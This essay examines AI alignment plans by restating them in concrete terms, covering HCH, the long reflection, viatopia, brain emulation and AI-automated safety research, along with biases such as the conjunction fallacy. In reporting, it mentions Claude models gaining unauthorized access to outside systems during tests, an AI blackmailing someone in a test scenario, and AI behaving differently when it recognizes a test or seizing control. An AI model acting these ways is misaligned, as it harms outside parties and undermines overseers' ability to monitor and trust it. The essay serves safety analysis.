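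The AI can reason about what the person would write without anyone having to run any of this, much as a mathematician can prove facts about a number too long to print. It might be confident from the start that the person wouldn't want everyone dead, and remain uncertain about the rest. Christiano claims only that the definition was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without restriction would not obviously cause a disaster. He does not consider it an adequate solution.

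The physical equivalent is one person locked in an office with an excellent computer and a sheet of paper. Whatever the person writes on the paper becomes the purpose of the most powerful machine in the world. Armstrong's house is more cautious because it has several researchers who can disagree. A panel would want to know who chooses the person, and what happens if that person breaks down in the first year or hands in the paper out of boredom.

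A defender can answer that the occupant has enough computing power to create colleagues, test different rules for discussion and hand the decision to a better group. As with the simulated researchers, this works only if nothing goes wrong in the first few months, and here one person has to get through those months alone.

A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* prefers Christiano's design to a rival one because it assumes less about what morality is, but worries that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, especially on how they compete for status. The office in Christiano's design removes that competition. Without an audience, the occupant might think more honestly, or might lose interest in values that mattered only around other people.

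Christiano's definition is precise enough for a mathematician to work with, but a reader can't tell from it what the occupant's second year is like. A reviewer who asks only for precision would approve it too quickly.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano later proposed replacing one long deliberation with many short ones. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a person answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine gives exactly the answers that this person would give with the help of the same kind of machine. The person is in effect consulting copies of themselves, who consult further copies. HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano said it was, for the time being, the best precisely specified model of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also called it "pretty problematic".

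Suppose the question is whether to allow a new kind of AI system. The first person might split it into five smaller questions, such as what the system could damage and who could switch it off. A copy splits each of these further, until the questions are small enough to answer directly. The copies then pass their answers back up to the first person.

The definition sets no limit on how long this continues, which causes a logical problem. cousin_it, a commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH*, points out that many different machines might satisfy the definition, some of them weird. For example, if the person repeats whatever the machine says, a machine that always answers "yes" fits the definition, and so does one that always answers "no". The planner can avoid this problem by fixing the number of levels and giving the people at the bottom no machine.

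#### The cost in staff time

A finite version has a physical equivalent, an office in which people answer questions by delegating parts of them. If each person asks five sub-questions and there are *d* levels below the first person, the number of consultations is

(5^(d+1) − 1) / 4

The table assumes half an hour for each consultation and a working year of 1,800 hours.

| Levels below the first | Consultations | Hours | Working years |
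|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 15.5 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 781 | 390.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 19,531 | 9,766 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 12,207,031 | 6.1 million | 3,391 |

With six levels, one question takes about as much work as five or six employees do in a year. At $50 an hour, that costs roughly $490,000, which a government might well pay for an important question. With ten levels, the cost is about $305 million. If people work in parallel, the six-level answer takes three and a half hours, but the bottom level alone needs 15,625 people.

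The original plan mostly avoids this objection, because imitations of a person could be far cheaper than the person. But giving each person only half an hour is still a problem. Someone at the bottom might have to judge whether a five-year contract with no way out is fair, without knowing that the contract is between humanity and an AI. The planner could pass down more background, but reading it would leave each person less time to think. Giving each person a week instead would help a good deal, but would multiply the hours by 80.

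Mistakes may be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose each person relies on five sub-answers, makes a serious mistake of their own in 1% of consultations, and can also go wrong by relying on a bad sub-answer. If the person above misses 10% of bad sub-answers, the final answer is wrong about 2% of the time with either six or ten levels. If they miss 30%, the final answer is wrong 24% of the time with six levels and 55% with ten. With five sub-answers per person, people correct errors faster than they accumulate only if they miss fewer than 20% of bad sub-answers.

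These figures are invented, and they assume mistakes are independent. Copies of one person would tend to make the same mistakes, so asking a second copy to check would help less than asking a stranger.

#### Ought's trials with real people

Ought, a nonprofit research lab founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, spent several years testing this kind of work with human participants. It wanted to know when a group can do a complex task with each member seeing only a small part of it.

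*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which Ought published in January 2020, describes an experiment in judging arguments about film reviews. The researchers wrote short structured arguments for true and false claims about a review. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was sound. An argument for a false claim should contain at least one step that looks wrong even on its own.

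The method caught some of the bad arguments, but participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought called the method brittle in its current form, even for arguments of one to five steps, and expected more kinds of evidence, larger arguments and better guidelines to improve the results.

The disagreement is the worrying part for HCH, because HCH depends on how often people catch a bad step. The experiment didn't measure that rate for questions like those about AI policy. The researchers also wrote the arguments, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can split a hard question into useful parts by themselves, which HCH needs at every level except the last. And a question about how to weigh freedom against safety has no text to check the answer against, as a question about a film review does.

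The trials can't show that HCH would fail, either. The participants were strangers with different standards, whereas copies of one careful person would at least use words the same way and could practise together. The basic operation seems to have worked to some extent on easy material, but nobody had tested it at anything near the depth or difficulty the plan requires. A reviewer could ask for such a test, because a six-level question costs less than many research grants.

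### The long reflection

In the long reflection, society itself does the thinking. In a passage that Hanson quotes at length, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) describes three phases for humanity. People would first reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to a low level and keep it there. They would then take their time to work out what they really want, and only afterwards take bold steps that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology.

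Not all supporters of the long reflection regarded it as a finished plan. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford asked in its research agenda whether humanity will ever be in a position to need one and, if so, how to implement it (reproduced in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

Hanson's objection is one answer to that question. He argues that irreversible change is common and mostly comes from many small choices that add up within a few decades. To prevent it for centuries, somebody would have to control far more than nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, and would need enough power to be called a "world government". People would also get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

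Suppose the long reflection had begun in 1955, and five years later a company applied to sell a contraceptive pill, one of thousands of applications that year. To apply the rule, an official would have had to decide whether the pill might change society irreversibly. It probably did, by changing when people had children and whether women stayed in work, but the application would have been mostly about hormone doses and side effects. An official who approved it would have missed one of the largest social changes of the century, and one who refused it would have stopped millions of people from planning their families.

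Ord might reply that this is the wrong rule. He thinks existential security is best achieved with the bare minimum of binding international constraints, and he asks people to be confident only about the broad shape of their aims before each irreversible step. The official would then forbid only a few acts, such as settling other star systems, and would allow the pill. This version is much more feasible, but it no longer keeps society from changing while people reflect, so the values under discussion may shift for reasons unrelated to the discussion.

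Suppose 190 countries must all agree to end the reflection, and each has a 95% chance of agreeing each year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree in a given year is 0.95¹⁹⁰, or about 0.006%, so the expected wait is around 17,000 years, even though nearly everybody wants to stop. If a two-thirds majority were enough, the reflection would almost certainly end in the first year. Hanson is right about unanimity, but a planner could avoid this problem with a lower threshold, or with a law that lapses unless people renew it.

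Reaching safety can also conflict with preserving choices. EA Forum's *Long reflection* records that critics doubt the two stages, reaching safety and then reflecting, can be separated. An authority strong enough to stop every laboratory from making a dangerous virus would be hard to abolish, so by creating it humanity would have made a momentous decision before the reflection began.

#### Replies to Hanson

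In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter grants that the idea is rather dystopian but thinks the alternatives are worse, including destruction by AI and severe value drift under economic pressure. The commenter adds that most of human history was very static compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution, and that many people dislike change. A static society may therefore be less alien than Hanson suggests. The precedent is imperfect because poverty and slow communication kept those societies stable, and nobody had to stop people from using technology they already had.

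Another participant attributes the dispute to values, because Hanson doesn't seem to mind a future that contains little of what people value today. Hanson rejects this explanation in what appears to be his own reply. He considers an unregulated society of emulated people better than an eternal long reflection. He also doubts that a century of reflection would produce rules that improved such a society. His main disagreement is about whether the reflection would work, and being fond of philosophy doesn't show that it would.

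The discussion also raises timing. If the reflection takes centuries and powerful AI arrives within decades, its conclusions may come too late to matter.

#### Whether a pause would improve thinking

Even a peaceful and voluntary pause might make people worse at reflecting. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that trade, engineering and military competition reward careful thought because people who misunderstand the world fail at them. It also argues that without growth, people can get richer only at others' expense, and they use moral arguments to do so. As evidence, the post cites Japan's centuries of isolation, which produced no great intellectual advance that its author knows of. One country is weak evidence, and philosophers and mathematicians have often done good work without market pressure.

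The post's best passage shows how two suggestions by the philosopher William MacAskill could conflict. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposes fairly free migration during the reflection, because people who move to another society provide some evidence that it is better. He also wants to stop any culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, perhaps with laws against a country becoming too populous. The post points out that the United States and its allies may already be that strong. They might have to close their borders immediately, and then nobody could learn anything from how many people wanted to come. Each suggestion sounds reasonable on its own, and the conflict becomes apparent only when they are applied to a specific country.

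*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which defends markets and democracy as the way to govern the far future, argues that some proposals sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice. One example is the long reflection, in which a society deliberates for a long time before making any radical change. Free societies tend to grow, and an economy growing at 3% a year becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years. A two-century reflection would therefore have to prevent even modest growth. If the long reflection permits growth, Goldstein and Salib wonder what it adds, since democracies have already been debating and revising their values for centuries.

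Goldstein and Salib also consider leaving the reflection to a superintelligent AI, which might do millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour, so the economy would not have to stop. But if the AI reaches conclusions that most people reject, society must either force everyone to obey or let the AI argue its case like anybody else. Goldstein and Salib suspect that an AI that could only argue would have little effect. This may be too pessimistic, because an adviser with no power can still change minds over a few decades, and people could adopt the conclusions they found convincing.

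Goldstein and Salib's own proposal should get the same scrutiny. "Markets governed democratically" doesn't specify who votes once someone can copy an AI voter a million times overnight. They acknowledge this problem and expect that liberal institutions may need radical changes. A reviewer who judges the long reflection by its worst implementation should apply the same standard to liberal democracy, rather than judging it by its principles.

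### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, which he sets out in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very powerful AI. The essay defines a viatopia as a stage from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers look for before they know where to go. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he accepts that AI might make the reflection quite short in calendar time. A short reflection would avoid much of Hanson's objection, because nobody would have to hold society still for centuries.

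The newsletter also defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Goldstein and Salib test this threshold with an example. A small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum. Keeping democracy would certainly produce one worth 45%. The coup has an expected value of 10% of the maximum, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia. MacAskill never recommends maximizing that chance, and could prefer the option with the higher expected value. The example still shows that the definition describes a target but gives no rule for choosing between ways of reaching it.

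The essay's list of things that might help includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, keeping many futures possible, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win. MacAskill calls the list provisional and leaves the details for later essays. Almost anyone could agree with it, which makes it a good basis for discussion but hard to criticize. A commenter on *peterbarnett's Shortform*, who broadly supports the idea, thinks it sounds less weird than specific utopias and wouldn't be surprised if Forethought talked about it more for that reason. This is one reader's guess about motives, but if a plan gains support by sounding normal, reviewers should take extra care to find out what its supporters have agreed to.

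A reader of the newsletter objects to the word "we", saying that most people are unwilling to have such a discussion and the rest can't agree. Somebody has to run the public debates and decide which arguments count as better. The list also calls for decision-making structures that are hard to overturn and for keeping many options open. Suppose a world assembly adopts a constitution that only a nine-tenths majority can amend. That would protect the debates from a coup, but if the assembly had given some countries too many seats, a tenth of its members could keep the mistake in place.

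## Plans that rely on brain emulation or AI researchers

Someone who doubts that an AI could predict what wiser people would want might prefer to emulate the brains of trusted researchers, so that many copies of them could work on AI safety faster. Another option is to have AI systems do the research instead. Neuroscientists can't yet emulate even a worm, but AI companies already have AI do parts of their safety research.

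### How far brain emulation has come

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original, and an emulation if it gives them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

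To build an emulation, researchers have to record the activity of a living brain, map its wiring after death, and fit a computer model to both sets of data. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. For the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the record is roughly half. Mapping the wiring is further along. Several worms and fruit flies have complete wiring diagrams, including the male fly whose brain and nerve cord are pictured in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). In humans, the largest piece mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

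Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, provided that emulations of small animals succeed first. It could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. Schons doesn't expect AI to shorten the wait much, because much of the work is handling brain tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. In the nearest attempt so far, in 2024, researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics processors to model 86 billion simplified neurons, but they had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan.

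Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that an emulation is accurate. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs. After the release of the male fly's wiring diagram, people also posted videos of a "fly brain" playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with available code didn't run the full loop from sensing to movement. An emulated researcher might likewise talk sensibly about AI safety because of the software that fills gaps in the brain data.

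### Hiring an emulated researcher

The case for emulation is that it might provide researchers who are better than any living person and already have human values. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers it a possible way forward if ordinary people, even with AI help, are not clever enough to make very powerful AI safe. Schons also took up the subject largely for safety reasons, hoping that AI modelled on human brains would share human values, but is now less sure because AI is developing so fast.

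Timing is an obvious difficulty. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, nearly two decades before even Schons's optimistic date. The plan therefore needs either a very long pause in AI development or AI systems that do most of the neuroscience. In the second case, people would have to trust those systems before the emulated researchers existed to check them.

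The planner also has to find a volunteer whose brain can be mapped. Mapping the brain's wiring destroys the brain, because technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice. The volunteer must therefore already be dead or be willing to die for the project. Recording the living brain beforehand might mean inserting electrodes, or genetically altering neurons so that they glow when active. A consent form would have to cover all this, as well as how many copies the project may run, for how long, and whether it may edit or delete them. The volunteer can sign on the copies' behalf, but the copies cannot give their own consent before they exist.

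Planners may not even be able to choose the volunteer. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains and to resemble no particular person. If that is right, a planner who wanted copies of an admired researcher would instead get a stranger with no track record, and it is unclear what that stranger would remember or whether they would know anything about AI. The claim that emulations would have "human values by default" is much less reassuring if nobody knows whose values those would be.

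The emulated brain also needs a body, or at least signals to replace touch, hunger and hormones, and it needs contact with others. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their report, so the planner needs another source on whether such a life would be bearable.

Schons estimates that emulating one human brain would take about 20,000 graphics processors, even with the simplest possible model neurons. A hundred emulated researchers would need two million. Only a government or a very large company could supply that many, and the company might be the one whose AI the researchers are supposed to assess. A contract could give an independent board the sole right to pause the emulations, but whoever controls the building could still cut the power.

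#### A thousandfold speed-up

Emulated researchers are attractive partly because they might think much faster than living ones. At a thousandfold speed-up, they would finish a ten-year project in less than four days. But a supervisor's eight-hour day would last 333 days for them, and the night that followed would last almost two years. If a board met once a month, the researchers would live through 82 years between meetings, which is plenty of time for their values to drift.

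The nearest physical equivalent is a research station on a remote island that sends a report by ship about once a year. But the station's head office has a year to read each report, while the supervisor of an emulated researcher has a day. If one emulated researcher writes 1,000 words per subjective day, the supervisor will receive a million words every 24 hours, which take about 67 hours to read.

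A supervisor could pause the researchers to review their work. Suppose they run for one subjective week, which takes ten minutes, and then stop for an hour while the supervisor reads. If this cycle runs only during office hours, ten subjective years take about 15 weeks. The speed-up falls from 1,000 to about 34, and each pause gives somebody another chance to edit or restart the researchers.

So far, though, emulation is too slow to be a practical way to do research. The Fudan model ran at 1/120th of normal speed. At that rate, emulated researchers would do four minutes of work in a supervisor's eight-hour day, and ten years of their work would take 1,200 years.

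### Having AI systems do the safety research

Unlike brain emulations, AI researchers don't require a scanned brain, and they already exist. Shah and colleagues expect that people alone won't be able to supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves, so AI will have to help. If AI also speeds up research dramatically, it may have to take on more of the safety work, because people would have too little time to notice problems. Automated safety research isn't their main focus, but they write that their approach can be adapted to it. Developers would first try to train a model without harmful goals, using AI to help judge its behaviour. In case that fails, they would also monitor the model and restrict its access, as a company might with an employee it doesn't fully trust.

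Carlsmith wants AI that can do every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Such an AI should be easier to build safely than a superintelligence, and it could then help with the harder problem of building a superintelligence safely. People could still evaluate the work as it appeared and step in only when they saw something wrong.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, goes further. It uses "deferring" to mean having AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage other dangers and make the strategic decisions. The essay defines full deference plainly, so a reviewer has less to rewrite. People trust the AI with everything, and if it turned out to be seriously misaligned, they would be in trouble because they no longer had control. The essay says that deferring in a rush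 poses huge risks and that having more time would be much better, but that it is probably the best option if there is no more time.

The plan relies on what the essay calls a "Basin of Good Deference". If the first AI systems are good enough, they will make their successors better aligned and wiser, and those successors will do the same. The author is fairly confident that something like this exists, but not about how it works or how hard it is to reach. Given a good start and a lead of about a month over outside dangers, the author puts the chance that the AI systems manage the risks at perhaps over 90%. The author also regrets that the essay doesn't give a clear picture of what deference requires, or enough examples. A reviewer would therefore underline "basin", and also the "group of humans" that the AI is supposed to keep letting correct it. The essay suggests some part of the US government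 for this group, but a reviewer would want to know which office, and what it could do if the AI refused.

### A company with very fast staff

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who work day and night at 30 times human speed, roughly the figure the Redwood essay mentions for AI about as clever as top experts. Each writes a report for every 100 hours of work, so they finish 7,200 reports a day. Ten managers who spend an hour on each report can read 80 a day, or one in 90. If 1% of the reports contain a serious mistake, the researchers produce 72 bad reports a day and the managers open, on average, fewer than one of them.

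The company's most important product is its next generation of staff. The current researchers assess whether their successors are safe to hire, and the managers approve the assessment. The successors then assess the generation after them. Most managers would object to staff vouching for their own replacements, although universities do something similar when professors choose new professors.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this arrangement can fail even if nobody on the staff is disloyal. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. Deciding whether the next AI is safe is a fuzzy task, because developers can't risk a catastrophe to see what the AI does. They have to run safer tests and judge what the results imply. As AI takes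 over more of this judging, people end up reading the results of research they didn't do, as a funding body does.

The reports may also share a flaw, as repeated runs of one simulator can. If three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous tendency, all three will miss it one time in a thousand if they are independent, but perhaps one time in ten if they rely on the same mistaken assumption. If the managers treat the studies as independent, they might underestimate the risk a hundredfold even though none of the studies contains a false statement.

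They could ask a second group of AI systems to check the 7,120 reports they don't have time to read themselves. This would help a great deal with careless errors, and probably with dishonest ones if the second group came from a different developer. It would help less with an assumption that all the systems had picked up from the same scientific papers.

#### Where the comparison fails

Some differences make AI staff harder to manage than people. Human researchers also want their managers' approval, but AI systems have been repeatedly adjusted towards whatever reviewers reward. Bowkis and colleagues expect this training to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so an experienced manager may look in the wrong places. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal to the model under test what the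 test is for. Copies of one model also have the same training, so they may share mistakes more often than human employees with different educations.

Other differences favour AI. In a later essay, Carlsmith points out that experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by law and ethics. A developer can quickly test an AI in a huge variety of situations. If it blackmails someone in one of them, the developer can change one detail at a time to find out why. No employer could learn as much about a job applicant, even for a post that requires great trust. These tests could make AI staff more predictable than human staff, as long as the AI doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test.

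The developer can't safely test the situation that matters most, in which the AI really could seize control. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Trust doesn't always require such a test. Carlsmith is confident that a best friend, Bob, wouldn't commit murder if given the chance, though Bob has never had one. But people have long experience of friends like Bob, and very little of AI systems that could get away with taking over.

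### Ten theorems or ten thousand years

Armstrong contrasted ten copies working on ten theorems for a week with one copy reflecting on morality for ten thousand years. The contrast applies to AI researchers as well as to copies of people. He suggested judging such plans by how long the thinking lasts, what kind of problem it concerns and how much information comes out. The theorem plan does well on all three. Somebody else can also check the proofs, which would still be an advantage if the copies took a century.

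The narrow plan now has a close real-world counterpart. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. As the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent increases faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The number needed for the determinant, a very similar quantity, does not grow this fast. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains that the proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This certifies them to a higher standard than mathematics journals normally require.

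Lean can check a proof regardless of how fast people read or whether the proof makes sense to anyone. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a proof with 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 2.7 working years to read at one line a second. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The paper had a Lean certificate, but in a post on Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, compares it to something written by a person on psychedelics.

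This is why checkable output matters so much to a safety plan. Armstrong's ten copies could quarrel, go insane or come to hate the people who made them, and a valid proof would still be valid. A moral conclusion can't be checked the way a proof can, so the same problems could corrupt it.

Most safety research falls between these extremes. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work: work that improves a measurable score, ordinary science and mathematics, and conceptual work that people can judge only by thinking about it. The table gives an example of how the need for trust grows.

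| Task for the AI researchers | How an outsider can check the result | What the outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Run the proof checker | That this theorem is the one the plan needs |
| Make a model cheat less often on a test | Run the test again | That less cheating on the test means less cheating elsewhere |
| Find out whether a training method prevents deception | Repeat the experiment | That the result holds for more capable models |
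| Decide whether the next model is safe to release | Read the argument and look for gaps | Many judgements about what the evidence implies |
| Work out what humanity should value | Read the conclusion and think about it | Nearly everything |

Carlsmith hopes to start with the checkable work and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. For instance, an AI could run thousands of experiments on how to catch errors in arguments whose flaws are already known. This order is reasonable, but somebody then has to decide whether a method that catches planted errors also catches unknown ones, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are ready for that step. A reviewer should ask the planner which row of the table each task belongs to and who decides when to move down a row.

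### A simulation connected to the internet

A narrow task isn't safe if the AI can use any means to complete it. Armstrong's copies are supposed to affect the world only by handing over a proof or a counterexample, so the plan also depends on them having no other way to affect it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. One outside partner built all four tests.

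According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the incidents reflected a failure of operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better-behaved models might therefore have stopped despite the open connection, and a closed connection would have kept the same models from reaching anyone.

The case doesn't show that the word "simulation" made anyone less careful, since engineers also misconfigure networks that they describe in concrete terms. But "simulation" describes what the test was meant to be, while the safety of outsiders depended on a network connection. Rewriting the plan in concrete terms would have replaced the word with questions about that connection, such as who checks whether it works, how often, and who stops the test if it does.

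Without such a check, a fault can go unnoticed for months. One of the four incidents took place in January, and Anthropic discovered it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Trying to load an ordinary web page from inside each test environment before the test began would probably have exposed the fault in a few seconds.

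## How a concrete version can mislead

Asking about the network connection would have helped Anthropic because the connection was a real part of its tests. But many details in a concrete version are the reviewer's guesses, and some of the flaws the reviewer finds may come from those guesses rather than from the plan. Detail can also make a failure seem more likely than it is.

### Detailed stories that seem too likely

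Two things can't happen together more often than either one happens. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). The conjunction fallacy is judging the combination more likely than one of its parts.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Doctors made the same mistake. In a typical problem, 91% of internists thought a patient with a blood clot in the lung, or a similar condition, was more likely to have an unusual symptom together with a common one than to have the unusual symptom at all.

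Forecasting is closer to reviewing a plan. At a 1982 conference, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the suspension. The first group's average was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. Adding the invasion made the scenario less likely, but it gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension.

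Such stories seem to convince people by supplying a cause or motive. Concrete wording alone barely affected belief in the trivia experiments by Henderson and colleagues. But when Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a smuggler under police investigation, 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the question added a motive for the killing, which was to stop the employee talking to the police.

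A panel might similarly give a 10% chance to "the simulated researchers' report is wrong", but 20% to "the researchers split into factions, the majority silences its critics, and the report is wrong". Asking about the short version first, and then the long one, exposes the mistake. If the story reminded the panel's members of a real danger, they should correct the mistake by raising the first number to at least 20%, rather than by lowering the second.

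The evidence for the conjunction fallacy is good, but the effect depends on the example. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered replication with 1,032 people. One group estimated that, on average, about 10 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, while another estimated that about 19 were both bank tellers and feminists. The effect did not appear in a second example, which described James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists. People estimated that slightly fewer men like him were both Republicans and artists than were Republicans.

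*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that letting people consult one another dramatically reduced the error, especially in groups of three, and that small rewards for correct answers also reduced it. A review panel may therefore do better than its members alone. However, most arguments about safety plans, unlike the Linda problem, don't have an answer that one person can prove to the others.

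Yudkowsky advises people to be specific, but he also warns in *Conjunction Fallacy* that the details futurists add to a prediction can make it sound more plausible while making it less probable. The two pieces of advice are compatible, because a specific story is worth writing down if that makes it easier to check, even though being easy to check is no reason to believe it.

### Imagining a failure until it seems likely

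Explaining how something might happen can make people think it will. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which people read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or giving money to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was invented but still came to think it more likely. Imagining an event may be enough, even without explaining it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports that imagining a Jimmy Carter victory before the 1976 American presidential election raised students' estimates of his chances.

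*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such studies, suggests that people temporarily assume the event is true, ask how well it fits the evidence, and then fail to give the alternatives the same attention. Someone working out how twelve researchers would come to hate one another is doing much the same.

The effect has limits. In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D’Argembeau (2023) had people repeatedly imagine events in their own near future, such as a museum visit. Every kind of event became more detailed in their minds, but their belief that it would happen rose only if they had been uncertain about it. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, covers related research in which people imagine childhood events that probably never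 happened to them. Imagining the events significantly increased belief in 11 of 17 tests, and only a minority of participants changed their ratings. Reviewers of a simulation plan are probably vulnerable to the effect, since nobody can be confident about how simulated researchers would behave.

Explaining a second outcome is an easy way to reduce this bias. Hirt and Markman found across three experiments that this worked even if the second outcome wasn't the opposite of the first, as long as it was plausible. A panel that has described how the researchers might quarrel should also describe how they might settle their differences, or how the plan might fail even if everyone cooperates. If its members can think of only one scenario, they should distrust their estimate of how likely it is.

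### Six steps at 80% each

Suppose a critic predicts that the residents of the ten-year house will form factions, that the larger faction will win every vote, and that the losers will stop objecting. The group then misses an error in its favourite method, recommends the method in its report, and the board carries out the recommendation. If each of these six steps has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of the whole story is

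0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Few people would guess a figure as low as 26% after hearing six likely steps. People misjudge such combinations even without a story to mislead them. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, participants made conjunction errors about drawing marbles from boxes, although their estimates for single draws reflected what was in each box. Multiplying the probabilities on paper is safer than guessing.

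The 26% is the chance of only one particular failure. If there are ten other ways for the plan to fail, each with an independent 5% chance, the total chance of failure is 1 − 0.74 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 56%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios favours outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

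The author's own story is also a series of steps. If success requires six things, including an accurate simulator and a well-chosen group, and each has an 80% chance, the plan has only a 26% chance of succeeding. Either side can make the other's story look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. Readers can guard against this by checking that each figure takes the earlier steps into account. Once the losers have stopped objecting, for instance, the later steps may be almost certain. If all six chances were 95%, the plan would have a 74% chance of succeeding.

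### The Chinese room

A physical equivalent can also mislead by including a feature that the original lacks. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this happens in a thought experiment that John Searle described in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. Since the man still doesn't understand Chinese, Searle concluded that a computer wouldn't understand it merely by running the right program.

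The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a story like this an intuition pump, because it is designed to produce a strong intuition. He thinks this one misleads people by making the program seem small. In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books in June 1982, he objected to Searle's phrase "bits of paper", because a man with some bits of paper doesn't sound very different from a man on his own. Dennett argued that a fairer comparison was a man with the Library of Congress and all its staff, since a program that could pass as a Chinese speaker would be enormous. That sounds more like a system that could do something none of its members can. The program would also be slow to run by hand. If one answer took 200 billion simple steps, a man who did one step a second would need more than 6,000 years.

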